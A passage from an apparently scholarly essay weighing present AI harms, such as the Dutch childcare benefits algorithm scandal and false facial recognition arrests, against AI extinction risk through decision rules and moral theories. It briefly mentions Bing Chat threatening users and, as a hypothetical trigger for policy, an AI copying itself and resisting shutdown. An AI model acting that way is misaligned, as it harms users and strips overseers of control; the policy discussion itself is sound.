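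Another problem with maximin is that its result depends on what she counts. The table counts lives saved. If she counts expected deaths instead, the worst case for either project is a risk of 12%, which means 984 million deaths. The extinction project would reduce that number by 98,400 and the rival by only 1,000, so maximin now selects the extinction project, even though neither the projects nor the evidence has changed. Regret avoids this problem because it compares the two projects at the same probability.

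The permissive rule doesn't tacitly assume a probability, but it can't support a claim that the legislature must put present harms first, because it lets a member who prefers the extinction project vote for it without making a mistake.

Not knowing the probability is therefore not enough to settle which harms should come first. A critic who says the risk is unknowable also has to choose a decision rule and defend it against the alternatives, and that choice may affect the answer more than the unknown probability does.

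### Precaution

Maximin is better known as a rule for avoiding disasters than for ignoring them. Many writers use it to interpret the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious harm. On its own, maximin can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

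The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
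4. The threats are realistic.

Showing that the probability of AI extinction can't be estimated helps to establish the first condition. The premise critics use to dismiss the risk therefore also supports an argument for taking precautions against it.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Extinction is unacceptable, and Hansson's tests give some reason to call the threat realistic. But the legislature can't be indifferent to what it gives up if the rival project would save the equivalent of 1,000 people. The extinction project also doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because 99.99% of the risk would remain. Gardiner's principle suits a choice in which one option rules out the disaster. An enforceable worldwide ban on superintelligence might come close to doing so, though people who expect AI to cure cancer would say they do care about the gains they'd give up.

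Writers on precaution also disagree about which rule is the cautious one. In 1997 Hansson imagined a lake that was dying for reasons nobody fully understood. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover by itself, or might fail. It would also do some harm to animals that drank from the lake. Minimizing regret favors adding it, because the greatest regret would be letting the lake die when the chemical could have saved it. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst possible outcome is a dead lake with the chemical in it.

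Hansson considered maximin the precautionary choice. Others have preferred to minimize regret because doing so gives some weight to the benefits people give up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's attempt to capture the central cases in one principle and argues that several practices used in navigation match people's intuitions better. So a politician who promises a precautionary approach to AI has not yet said what she would do.

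### How much evidence a policy needs

Politicians rarely debate decision rules, but they do argue about how much evidence a law needs. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics, including Narayanan, argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies.

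Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. And a lack of accidents can be misleading when a danger has no precedent. It misled the engineers of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986.

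They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that demanding evidence can be a way of stalling, but not that everyone who demands it is stalling. The comparison also fits present harms better than extinction, because tobacco was already killing people.

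A high standard of evidence can also delay action on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford technology center, who dismissed AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no massive evidence of it. They point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases remain and are harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. A legislature that demanded a firm number before acting would have trouble with the rival project too, because that project's figure of 1,000 deaths' worth of harm also has to be estimated.

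Present harms still have an advantage, because investigators can confirm and count them, which nobody can do for extinction. A single documented case, for example, proves that AI-assisted fraud happens.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

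Casper and colleagues consider the burden slight. They say the main danger of registration is that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. Independent risk assessments would be a greater burden, especially for small developers, though the largest companies had already promised to carry out many of the measures. Another objection is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

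By July 2025 Bommasani and his coauthors, joined by three others, were calling for many of the same measures. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal action. They too warned that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty. They put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Asking about marginal risk is sensible for a chatbot that gives advice on making a virus, but it does little to narrow the debate about superintelligence, which has no existing equivalent.

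They also recommended if-then rules, in which policymakers agree beforehand what they will do if particular evidence appears. Such a rule would suit a legislature that puts present harms first by default. It might agree to move $20 million to extinction research if outside evaluators found that an AI could copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. Members could vote for the rule whether they thought this would never happen or expected it within a year.

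The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly, partly because companies keep much of it to themselves. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The report recommends no particular policy. Which mistake is worse depends on how burdensome the measure is and how easily a government could reverse it. A reporting requirement is easy to repeal, whereas a long ban on AI research could drive away a country's best researchers.

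Gathering more evidence now has broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, favors more transparency and reporting from the leading developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, though it is too early to tell how useful they will be.

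Better reporting may do little to settle the probability of extinction. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration didn't expect that resolving even one of their best cruxes would bring the two sides much closer. But incident reports could show how much harm AI-assisted fraud does, and safety tests could show which alignment methods work on current models. With better estimates of what each project would achieve, the legislature might be able to choose between them even if the probability of extinction remained unknown.

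## Why might harms to marginalized people have a stronger moral claim?

Better reporting could show the legislature how many people each project would help, and by how much. The legislature would still have to decide whether help counts for more when it goes to people who were already badly off, or to people the state itself has wronged. Those who put present harms first on grounds of justice think it does. A Dutch scandal involving an algorithm is an example of the kind of harm they mean.

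### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a self-learning algorithm that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. It treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Civil servants then investigated the applications it selected.

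According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds of selection in 2014 were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else, and in 2018 they were 5.7 times as high. If the algorithm picked 1 in 100 other applicants, the 2014 figure would mean it picked about 8 in 100 applicants of foreign descent. These figures don't show how much of the gap came from the use of nationality.

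Officials cut off benefits without looking at the individual case, demanded far too many documents, or rejected claims over the slightest irregularity. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists these among the criteria for recognizing a parent as a victim. Many families had to pay back years of benefits at once, and some lost their homes.

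By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims. In *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, her progress report as the responsible state secretary, Palmen (2026) explains that each victim is entitled to at least €30,000. The award includes €500 for every six months the trouble lasted. The average award is about €40,400, or roughly €1.77 billion in total.

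Many parents say their losses were larger than that. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had claimed further damages, and the ministry admitted that the committee originally handling these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. The ministry set up faster routes and aimed to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, but by October that target was "under pressure", according to a letter in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). The authorities had also taken some victims' children into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of all these care cases would not go ahead for now. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de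 Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

The figure of 43,753 isn't a count of people harmed by AI. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the algorithm a small but important part of the scandal, and officials made many of the worst decisions themselves. The figure may also be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not really been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, but refused to reassess the cases, which she said is the only way to find out. If NRC's figure is right, nearly 24,000 of the compensated parents were victims.

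### Who argues from justice

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini calls people harmed by AI systems "the excoded". In 2015 she found that face-detection software detected her dark-skinned face only when she put on a white mask. She and Gebru later tested commercial systems, which made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (Syed, 2023), an interview about her book, she described the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Detroit police had relied on a false facial recognition match, and Woodruff had contractions in a holding cell. Buolamwini thinks most discussions of AI governance leave out redress for people like Woodruff.

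*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), a book excerpt, describes patients who lose a transplant and tenants who lose a home because of an algorithm. Buolamwini calls such harms structural violence, a term the sociologist Johan Galtung coined for the ways institutions keep people from meeting basic needs. She supports a ban on autonomous weapons and doesn't oppose efforts to prevent lethal AI, but she argues that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones moves money and lawmakers' attention away from people who are already suffering.

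Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what humans can. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements behind the effort, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the movements' ideals to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its prejudices persist. In their view, the systems built in pursuit of AGI harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

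In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label explains anything. Even if the history linking these movements to eugenics is right, it can't settle who has the stronger moral claim. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a eugenicist, and researchers still use his methods, sometimes to detect discrimination. The charges about harm and unaccountable power would matter just as much if the movements had no such history.

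The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermists overlook present suffering because so many people could exist in the future. She extends the argument to AI companies in her talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), saying that projections of a happy digital future can't excuse neglecting present harms.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked in the journal *Science* on whose terms AI safety should proceed. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for research that treats AI as part of a wider social system.

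These writers mostly describe injustices rather than state a rule for ranking harms. Several theories in moral philosophy could supply one.

| Account | Claim | Whom it binds | Harms it covers | Kind of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority view (Parfit) | A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is | Anyone who can help | Harms to badly off people, whatever the cause | Extra weight, which large numbers can outweigh |
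| Stopping and repairing wrongs (Pogge, Shue) | People must stop wronging others and make good the damage | Those who took part in the wrong | Wrongful harm to anyone, rich or poor | A debt, due before optional spending |
| Structural injustice (Young) | Those who help sustain an unjust system share responsibility for changing it | Everyone who takes part, especially the powerful | Harms that come from a group's position in society | A reason for reform, with no fixed ranking |
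| Individual complaints (Scanlon) | A policy must be justifiable to each person separately | Everyone | Serious harm to any individual | The strongest complaint comes first, whatever the numbers |
| Fair procedure | People affected should have a say in which dangers get attention | Whoever sets the agenda | All harms, present or future | A say in the decision, but no guaranteed outcome |

### Extra weight for the worse off

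Derek Parfit set out the priority view in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* He wanted to explain why people should help the badly off without assuming that inequality is bad in itself. If inequality were bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would make them equal to the blind.

Almost everyone agrees that €1,000 does more for a poor family than for a rich one. On the priority view, even an equal gain in well-being matters more if it goes to the worse-off person. One way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's well-being instead of the well-being itself. Raising someone from 16 to 25 then adds 1 to the total, because the square root goes from 4 to 5. Raising someone from 64 to 73, also a gain of 9, adds only about 0.54. Other formulas would give the worse off more or less weight.

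In the legislature's calculation, the priority view could increase B, the harm that the rival project would prevent. If the people it helped counted double, B would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and the threshold from 0.12% to 0.24%. But the same weights must apply to everyone extinction would kill, including all the poorest people in the world, so the threshold changes only if the average weights of the two groups differ. A low-income family in Rotterdam is badly off by Dutch standards, but most of humanity lives on much less. The priority view might therefore lower the threshold when the present harm happens in a rich country.

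On this view, group membership also doesn't matter in itself. If police arrest a wealthy Black lawyer after a false match, helping the lawyer is less urgent than helping a poorer white man in the next cell, unless the arrest or a lifetime of racism has left the lawyer worse off overall. Buolamwini would probably say that this misses what was wrong with the arrest.

### Debts to people one has wronged

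Someone who dents a neighbor's car owes the neighbor the repair, even if the neighbor is rich. Giving the money to a malaria charity instead doesn't settle the debt, even if it does more good there.

Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right creates three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have been deprived. Thomas Pogge built on the duty to avoid harm in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He claimed that rich countries impose economic rules that foreseeably keep the global poor in poverty, in addition to failing to help them. He framed poverty as a harm because even people who recognize little obligation to help strangers usually accept a strict obligation not to harm them.

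This account fits the Dutch case best. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill used for GiveWell's top charities, €1.77 billion would save more than 400,000 lives, far more than compensation for the parents could. Very few people would think this entitled the Dutch government to keep the parents' money and send it abroad. The parents' claim doesn't depend on whether they are the neediest people the money could reach.

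This argument gives present harms less priority over extinction risk than it may seem to. If building a superintelligence seriously endangers people who never agreed to it, the company doing so is wronging them too, and has the same kind of duty to stop. Buolamwini similarly suggests that companies claiming to fear existential risk could prove it by not releasing the tools they think are so dangerous. Repair is different because nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction, which is a reason to be especially careful to avoid one.

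### Injustice without a wrongdoer

Some harms have no obvious culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer is converting the building. The places she can afford are far from her job, and when she finally finds an apartment, she can't pay the deposit. The landlords and agents she deals with all obey the law, and some are kind to her. Young still considered it unjust that people in Sandy's position are so vulnerable to homelessness.

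She concluded that everyone whose ordinary actions keep such a system going shares responsibility for changing it. Having this responsibility doesn't make them guilty, and no court could enforce it. People meet it by acting together, and those who have more power over the system or benefit more from it should do more.

An accurate algorithm could make Sandy's position worse. A tenant-screening program might correctly predict that she would sometimes fall behind on the rent, and reject her. She would have no error to correct and perhaps nobody to sue, but if every landlord in the city used the program, she could not rent a home there.

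The Dutch figures also suggest that the algorithm was only part of the problem. In 2014 the odds ratio was 16.1 for cases handled by the anti-fraud team CAF, almost double the algorithm's, and 5.3 for the tax authority's fraud blacklist. Switching off the algorithm would have left the team and the blacklist in place. Even deleting nationality from the model might have changed little. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a seemingly neutral detail, such as a postal code, can stand in for nationality.

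Crary thinks that people cannot detect injustice of this kind by calculating expected value. She argues that they have to know the history of a particular institution and whom it has harmed, whereas effective altruists and longtermists compare amounts of well-being from an abstract "god's eye" position. Some effective altruists answer that their method allows them to evaluate social movements and use qualitative evidence. Crary replies that it still prevents them from seeing what the movements are protesting.

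Crary is right that a table of benefit payments wouldn't reveal why officials distrusted certain families. But an analyst could read the history first and then estimate how many families a reform would protect. The harder problem for Crary is that recognizing an injustice doesn't determine how much of a limited budget should go to it. Young doesn't settle this either, because she thinks people should do their share of reforming the system but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how large that share is and which injustice to take on.

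### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a technician, Jones, who is getting extremely painful shocks from equipment that has fallen on his arm in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks someone should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's suffering.

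This rests on Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it would do to some individual, so a million viewers can't combine their small complaints into a big one.

Facial recognition can present a similar choice. If face scans saved every airline passenger two minutes but led police to arrest a few innocent people each year, the total time saved might outweigh the harm of the arrests. On Scanlon's account, a person in Woodruff's position has a much stronger complaint than any one passenger who would have to wait two more minutes.

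But unlike someone whose flight is delayed, each victim of extinction would lose her life, so her complaint would be at least as serious as that of someone wrongly arrested or denied a loan. Refusing to add complaints together therefore puts present harms first only if a complaint about a death becomes weaker when the death is unlikely.

Scanlon's view considerably weakens the longtermist argument. People who never exist can't complain about it, so the argument can no longer count the 10^16 future lives that lowered the threshold to one in a billion. A critic can use Scanlon against Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, but needs a different argument against someone who simply fears for people alive today.

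### Who sets the agenda

Lazar and Nelson asked on whose terms AI safety should proceed, which is a question about how a society chooses which dangers to work on. Lazar helped organize a meeting on the subject at Stanford in November 2023. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that the researcher Shazeda Ahmed told the meeting that AI safety was a close-knit community with its own forums, forecasts and prizes, and strong ties to effective altruism. Another speaker, Marie-Therese Png, said that people in poorer countries supply cheap labor for AI but often have no part in assessing its risks.

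Crary makes a related complaint about philanthropy. Rich donors get tax exemptions for foundations that shape public priorities, so voters lose money they could have directed themselves and have almost no control over how the foundations spend it.

One argument for including more people came from AI safety research itself. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied systems whose goals leave out some of the things a person cares about. They found that, under mild assumptions, such a system keeps improving what it measures by taking from what it doesn't, until the person is worse off than if it had never started. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics is the same if each of those things matters to a different person. The system then makes life worse and worse for the people left out. For example, a benefits office might reward its software for recovering money and ignore the harm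 to honest parents. The result may not hold where people's interests are linked, because then a system can't easily help one group by harming another.

Some evidence suggests that including more people changes the answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans, and the rules these groups wanted a language model to follow differed in important ways from those developers had written. Anthropic asked a representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The resulting model performed as well as one trained on the company's own principles and showed slightly less bias. In the Netherlands, officials did not recognize about 14,740 parents as victims after a first check, but did so after a fuller review that gave the parents more room to tell their own stories.

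None of these exercises asked people to rank present harms against extinction. If a representative assembly put extinction first, defenders of fair procedure would have to accept the result or find a flaw in the process. Marginalized people may also disagree with each other. This account can justify a complaint about how the current priorities came about, even if those priorities turned out to be right.

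### Harms that fall outside

Ball's list of urgent dangers included fraud and violations of artists' copyright. Suppose a criminal uses a cloned voice to cheat a banker out of $2 million, and a company trains a model on a millionaire novelist's books without permission. Both are present harms, but neither victim is marginalized.

Buolamwini's examples raise this difficulty. She counts artists among the excoded, and even the actor Tom Hanks, whose digital double advertised a service he had never endorsed. She says that nobody is immune and that marginalized people are at greater risk. This makes sense as a description of who gets hurt, but if Hanks is among the excoded, being excoded can't be what gives a poor tenant a stronger claim than other people.

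The novelist has a claim to compensation from the company, and the banker has one against the criminal. These claims rest on the wrong done, and would be the same if the novelist and the banker were poor. The priority view gives the claims little weight, and Young's account probably doesn't cover them unless the harm belongs to a wider pattern, such as the loss of a whole profession's bargaining power. A legislator could therefore accept that justice puts wrongful arrests and discriminatory benefit systems ahead of extinction research, and consistently rank copyright behind that research. She may have reasons unrelated to marginalization for putting copyright first, such as that a law would be cheap and effective.

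For a foundation that can spend its money on anything and wants to help the worst off, AI may not be the place to start. Under the priority view, a child who will die of malaria without a bed net has a stronger claim than most people denied a loan by an algorithm, so the view favors bed nets over both kinds of AI work.

### What a neutral funder owes

The Dutch state owes the parents compensation, but a Canadian foundation that has never built, sold or used an AI system does not, just as nobody has to pay a stranger's debts. The account that gives present victims their strictest claim therefore seems not to apply to such a foundation.

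Shue's other duties offer a partial answer. When those who should have avoided the harm also fail to repair it, other people may have to step in. With thousands of Dutch claims still open, the foundation could help, for example by paying independent experts to calculate parents' losses. But this would be aid, which the foundation doesn't owe the parents as strictly as the state owes them compensation. Aid to the parents would therefore compete with aid to everyone else, including people whom extinction research might save.

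Followers of Young might doubt that the foundation is neutral. Crary points out that technology fortunes pay for much of the research on extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found two of the institutes, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave one of them $650 million in 2021. A foundation funded by shares in AI companies profits from the systems that cause present harms, and it owes the people they harm more than an outsider would. Money from internet calls or cryptocurrency is much less closely connected to a false arrest in Detroit, so a critic has to trace the link for each donor.

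A legislature has a special responsibility for harms that its own agencies cause. If the police jail an innocent woman because of a false match, the public owes her compensation, and the state should stop using the system in that way. Stopping can be cheap, as with the ban Amnesty International asked governments to place on using nationality and ethnicity to score people for possible fraud or crime. The compensation would normally come out of general public funds, like other damages the state pays, so the $100 million for the dangers of AI would still be there to divide. When private companies or criminals cause the harm, the legislature's duty is to protect people, and it has the same duty towards those who might die in an AI catastrophe.

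## Can justice take precedence whatever the probabilities?

Whittaker doesn't mention any probability in her case for people whom AI already harms. Someone who agrees with her might conclude that the odds of extinction are irrelevant, so the legislature can stop arguing about Hubinger's 10%. They might mean that preventing an injustice always comes before reducing the risk of extinction. They might instead mean that harm to badly off people counts for so much more that the odds make no practical difference, or that someone facing a small risk of death has a weaker complaint than someone certain to suffer.

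### An absolute rule

Taken literally, the claim gives preventing injustice lexical priority over reducing extinction risk. Philosophers usually discuss lexical priority with goods of very different importance, such as saving one person's life and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Lazar notes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that many philosophers still put the life first, but few now believe in doing justice "though the heavens fall". An absolute rule about AI requires this second, harsher view, because the rule would put preventing one more wrongful arrest ahead of preventing certain extinction.

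A legislator who accepts this still needs to know what to do when an injustice is possible but not certain. Suppose the law says that officials must never take a benefit away from an innocent family, and an official is almost sure that a family has cheated. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply such a rule and finds a serious problem with each.

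If the official treated any chance of injustice as too high, he could never stop a fraudulent claim, because he can never be completely certain that it is fraudulent. By the same reasoning, no court could convict anyone. Giving injustice infinite weight in an expected-value calculation causes a similar problem, because an infinite loss multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a patient. The first has a 20% chance of killing her, the second 1% and the third one in 100 million. If her death has infinite weight, all three drugs are equally bad, and the doctor may give her any of them.

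Alternatively, the rule could apply only when the injustice is certain. It would then almost never apply, and the official could cut off a family that was 99% likely to be innocent.

A threshold seems more sensible. The official might stop the benefit only if the chance that the family is innocent is below 5%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), using an example that Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) describes in detail. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. She believes she should kill a murderer to save his victims but must never kill someone who is endangering people by accident. She can't tell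 whether either skier is doing it on purpose.

Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. Under a 5% threshold, she should shoot each skier, considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or almost 8%, so she must not shoot both.

Tarsney replies that the shooter faces two choices and should judge each separately, even if she could kill both skiers with one bullet. He admits that this has a strange consequence. If the only possible shot would hit both skiers, she faces a single choice with an 8% risk, so she has to let twenty people die. But she would be permitted to fire the same shot if she could also have shot them separately.

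If the threshold instead applied to everything an institution does, it would rule out most institutions. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which here would be 1 in 20,000. In a million trials they could still convict about 50 innocent people, so the chance of at least one injustice would be close to 100%. A benefits office that handled enough cases would have the same problem, however careful its officials were.

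Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, suggest looking at what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 4% risk, so the bystander may shoot both. But Huemer shows that a rule about each individual's risk can permit something much worse than what it forbids. A soldier could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could end it by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, with a nuclear missile that would certainly kill a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10%, the rule forbids the shot but permits the missile, because nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10%.

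### Better versions of the absolute rule

Defenders of lexical priority have found ways around some of these problems. Smith credits Chad Lee-Stronach with the idea of keeping two scores. An official would first compare the expected amount of injustice under each option and would consider other goods only to break a tie. This ranks the doctor's three drugs correctly. But it lets the slightest difference in the risk of injustice decide the choice, so Lee-Stronach and Smith both add that people may ignore very small risks. Smith would decide which risks are small enough to ignore by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, rather than by how improbable it is.

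In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2017) argue that absolutists can handle risk with ordinary expected-value reasoning. One way is to cap how much the lesser good can count, which Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, find more promising than giving the greater good infinite weight. Suppose a death counts as 1, and any number of headaches never total more than 0.1. One certain death then outweighs any number of headaches, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death counts as only 0.001, so enough headaches can outweigh it.

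This solution works well for headaches but less well for extinction. To put injustice first, a legislator would have to say that the deaths of 8.2 billion people together count for less than one wrongful arrest.

The solution also leaves open whether to judge single actions or whole sequences of them. Lazar points out that most people think it is permissible to drive to a shop for popcorn despite the tiny chance of killing someone on the way. But if enough people make enough of these trips, somebody will eventually be killed. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, says that the defence he and Lazar offered works only if there is a principled way to choose between judging single actions and judging sequences. The legislature had the same problem with a thousand small projects that were each negligible but important together.

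So even someone who gives justice absolute priority has to decide how much a small chance of injustice matters, and the odds of extinction may then become relevant again. If a company wrongs people by building a dangerous superintelligence without their consent, Hubinger's 10% is a 10% chance of the largest injustice in history. An absolutist could deny that an accidental extinction would be unjust, but she can't ignore the number just because she puts justice first.

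### How much extra weight?

Huemer's own solution is to give injustice a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the injustice will occur. The priority view also gives finite extra weight, but to people who are badly off rather than to people who have been wronged. In both cases, one can calculate how large the weight would have to be for present harms to come first.

In the threshold example, the extinction project saves p × 820,000 lives in expectation, and the rival prevents present harm as bad as 1,000 deaths. Let w be how much more the people helped by the rival count than the average person whom extinction would kill. The rival does more good, after weighting, if w is larger than

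p × 820,000 / 1,000 = 820 × p.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by the extinction project | Weight the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 984 | About 1 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 3,116 | 3.1 |
| 0.5% | 4,100 | 4.1 |
| 3% (experts, 2022) | 24,600 | 25 |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 82,000 | 82 |

A weight slightly above 4.1 means that if a legislator could rescue either one badly off person or four average people from a fire, she should rescue the one. Some people would accept that, especially if the state had put the badly off person in danger. With a weight slightly above 82, she should leave 82 average people in the fire to save one badly off person, which is much harder to accept.

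Under the square-root version of the priority view, the weight of a small benefit is proportional to 1/√x, where x is the recipient's well-being. A weight of 4.1 therefore requires the average person to be about 17 times (4.1²) as well off as the people the rival helps, and a weight of 82 requires a ratio of about 6,700. A formula that favored the badly off more strongly would need less inequality.

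Any fixed weight only changes how high the risk of extinction must be for the extinction project to come first. A legislator who counts the rival project's beneficiaries ten times as much should put them first if the risk is below about 1.2%. She would choose the rival if she trusted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and the extinction project if she trusted the experts' estimate of 3%. If she also counted 10^16 future lives, she would have to count the rival's beneficiaries five million times as much to put them first at a risk of 0.5%.

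### Complaints before the outcome

Scanlon's theory avoids these totals because it compares individuals one at a time. Whether it favors present victims depends on whether we measure a person's complaint before the outcome (ex ante) or after it (ex post). An ex ante complaint depends on how much a decision changes the person's own prospects, while an ex post complaint depends on what happens to whoever ends up being harmed.

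If the risk of extinction is 10%, the example project lowers each person's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Suppose the same money would free an innocent man who faces many years in prison after a false facial recognition match, and that those years would be a tenth as bad for him as dying. His complaint is then 10,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Even if extinction were certain, the project would lower each person's risk by 1 in 10,000, and his complaint would still be 1,000 times as strong. This argument depends less on the probability of extinction than the other arguments from justice do.

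The philosopher Emma Curran used this reasoning against longtermism in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). In the published version, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), she imagines a philanthropist called Arthur, who can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. But each patient would gain a near-certainty of survival, while each of the 100 million would gain only a 1-in-2-million better chance of it. If Arthur compares individuals' complaints one at a time, based on their prospects before the outcome is known, he must treat the patients. Curran notes that Johann Frick had already pointed out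 this consequence of such theories in 2015.

A less strict theory might let Arthur add up complaints as long as each is fairly strong compared with the complaint on the other side. For example, many people think he should save ten people from paralysis rather than one from death, but that he shouldn't let the one die to spare any number of people headaches. Curran tests whether a complaint about a tiny risk is strong enough by imagining that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. Harry would have a very small chance of being hit and killed if he crossed, but that wouldn't excuse letting the child die. Curran concludes that 100 million equally small risks don't add up to a reason for letting the patients die.

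Everyone in Arthur's country is already alive, so Curran's argument doesn't depend on the victims being future people. It therefore works against someone who fears extinction within a decade as well as against a longtermist.

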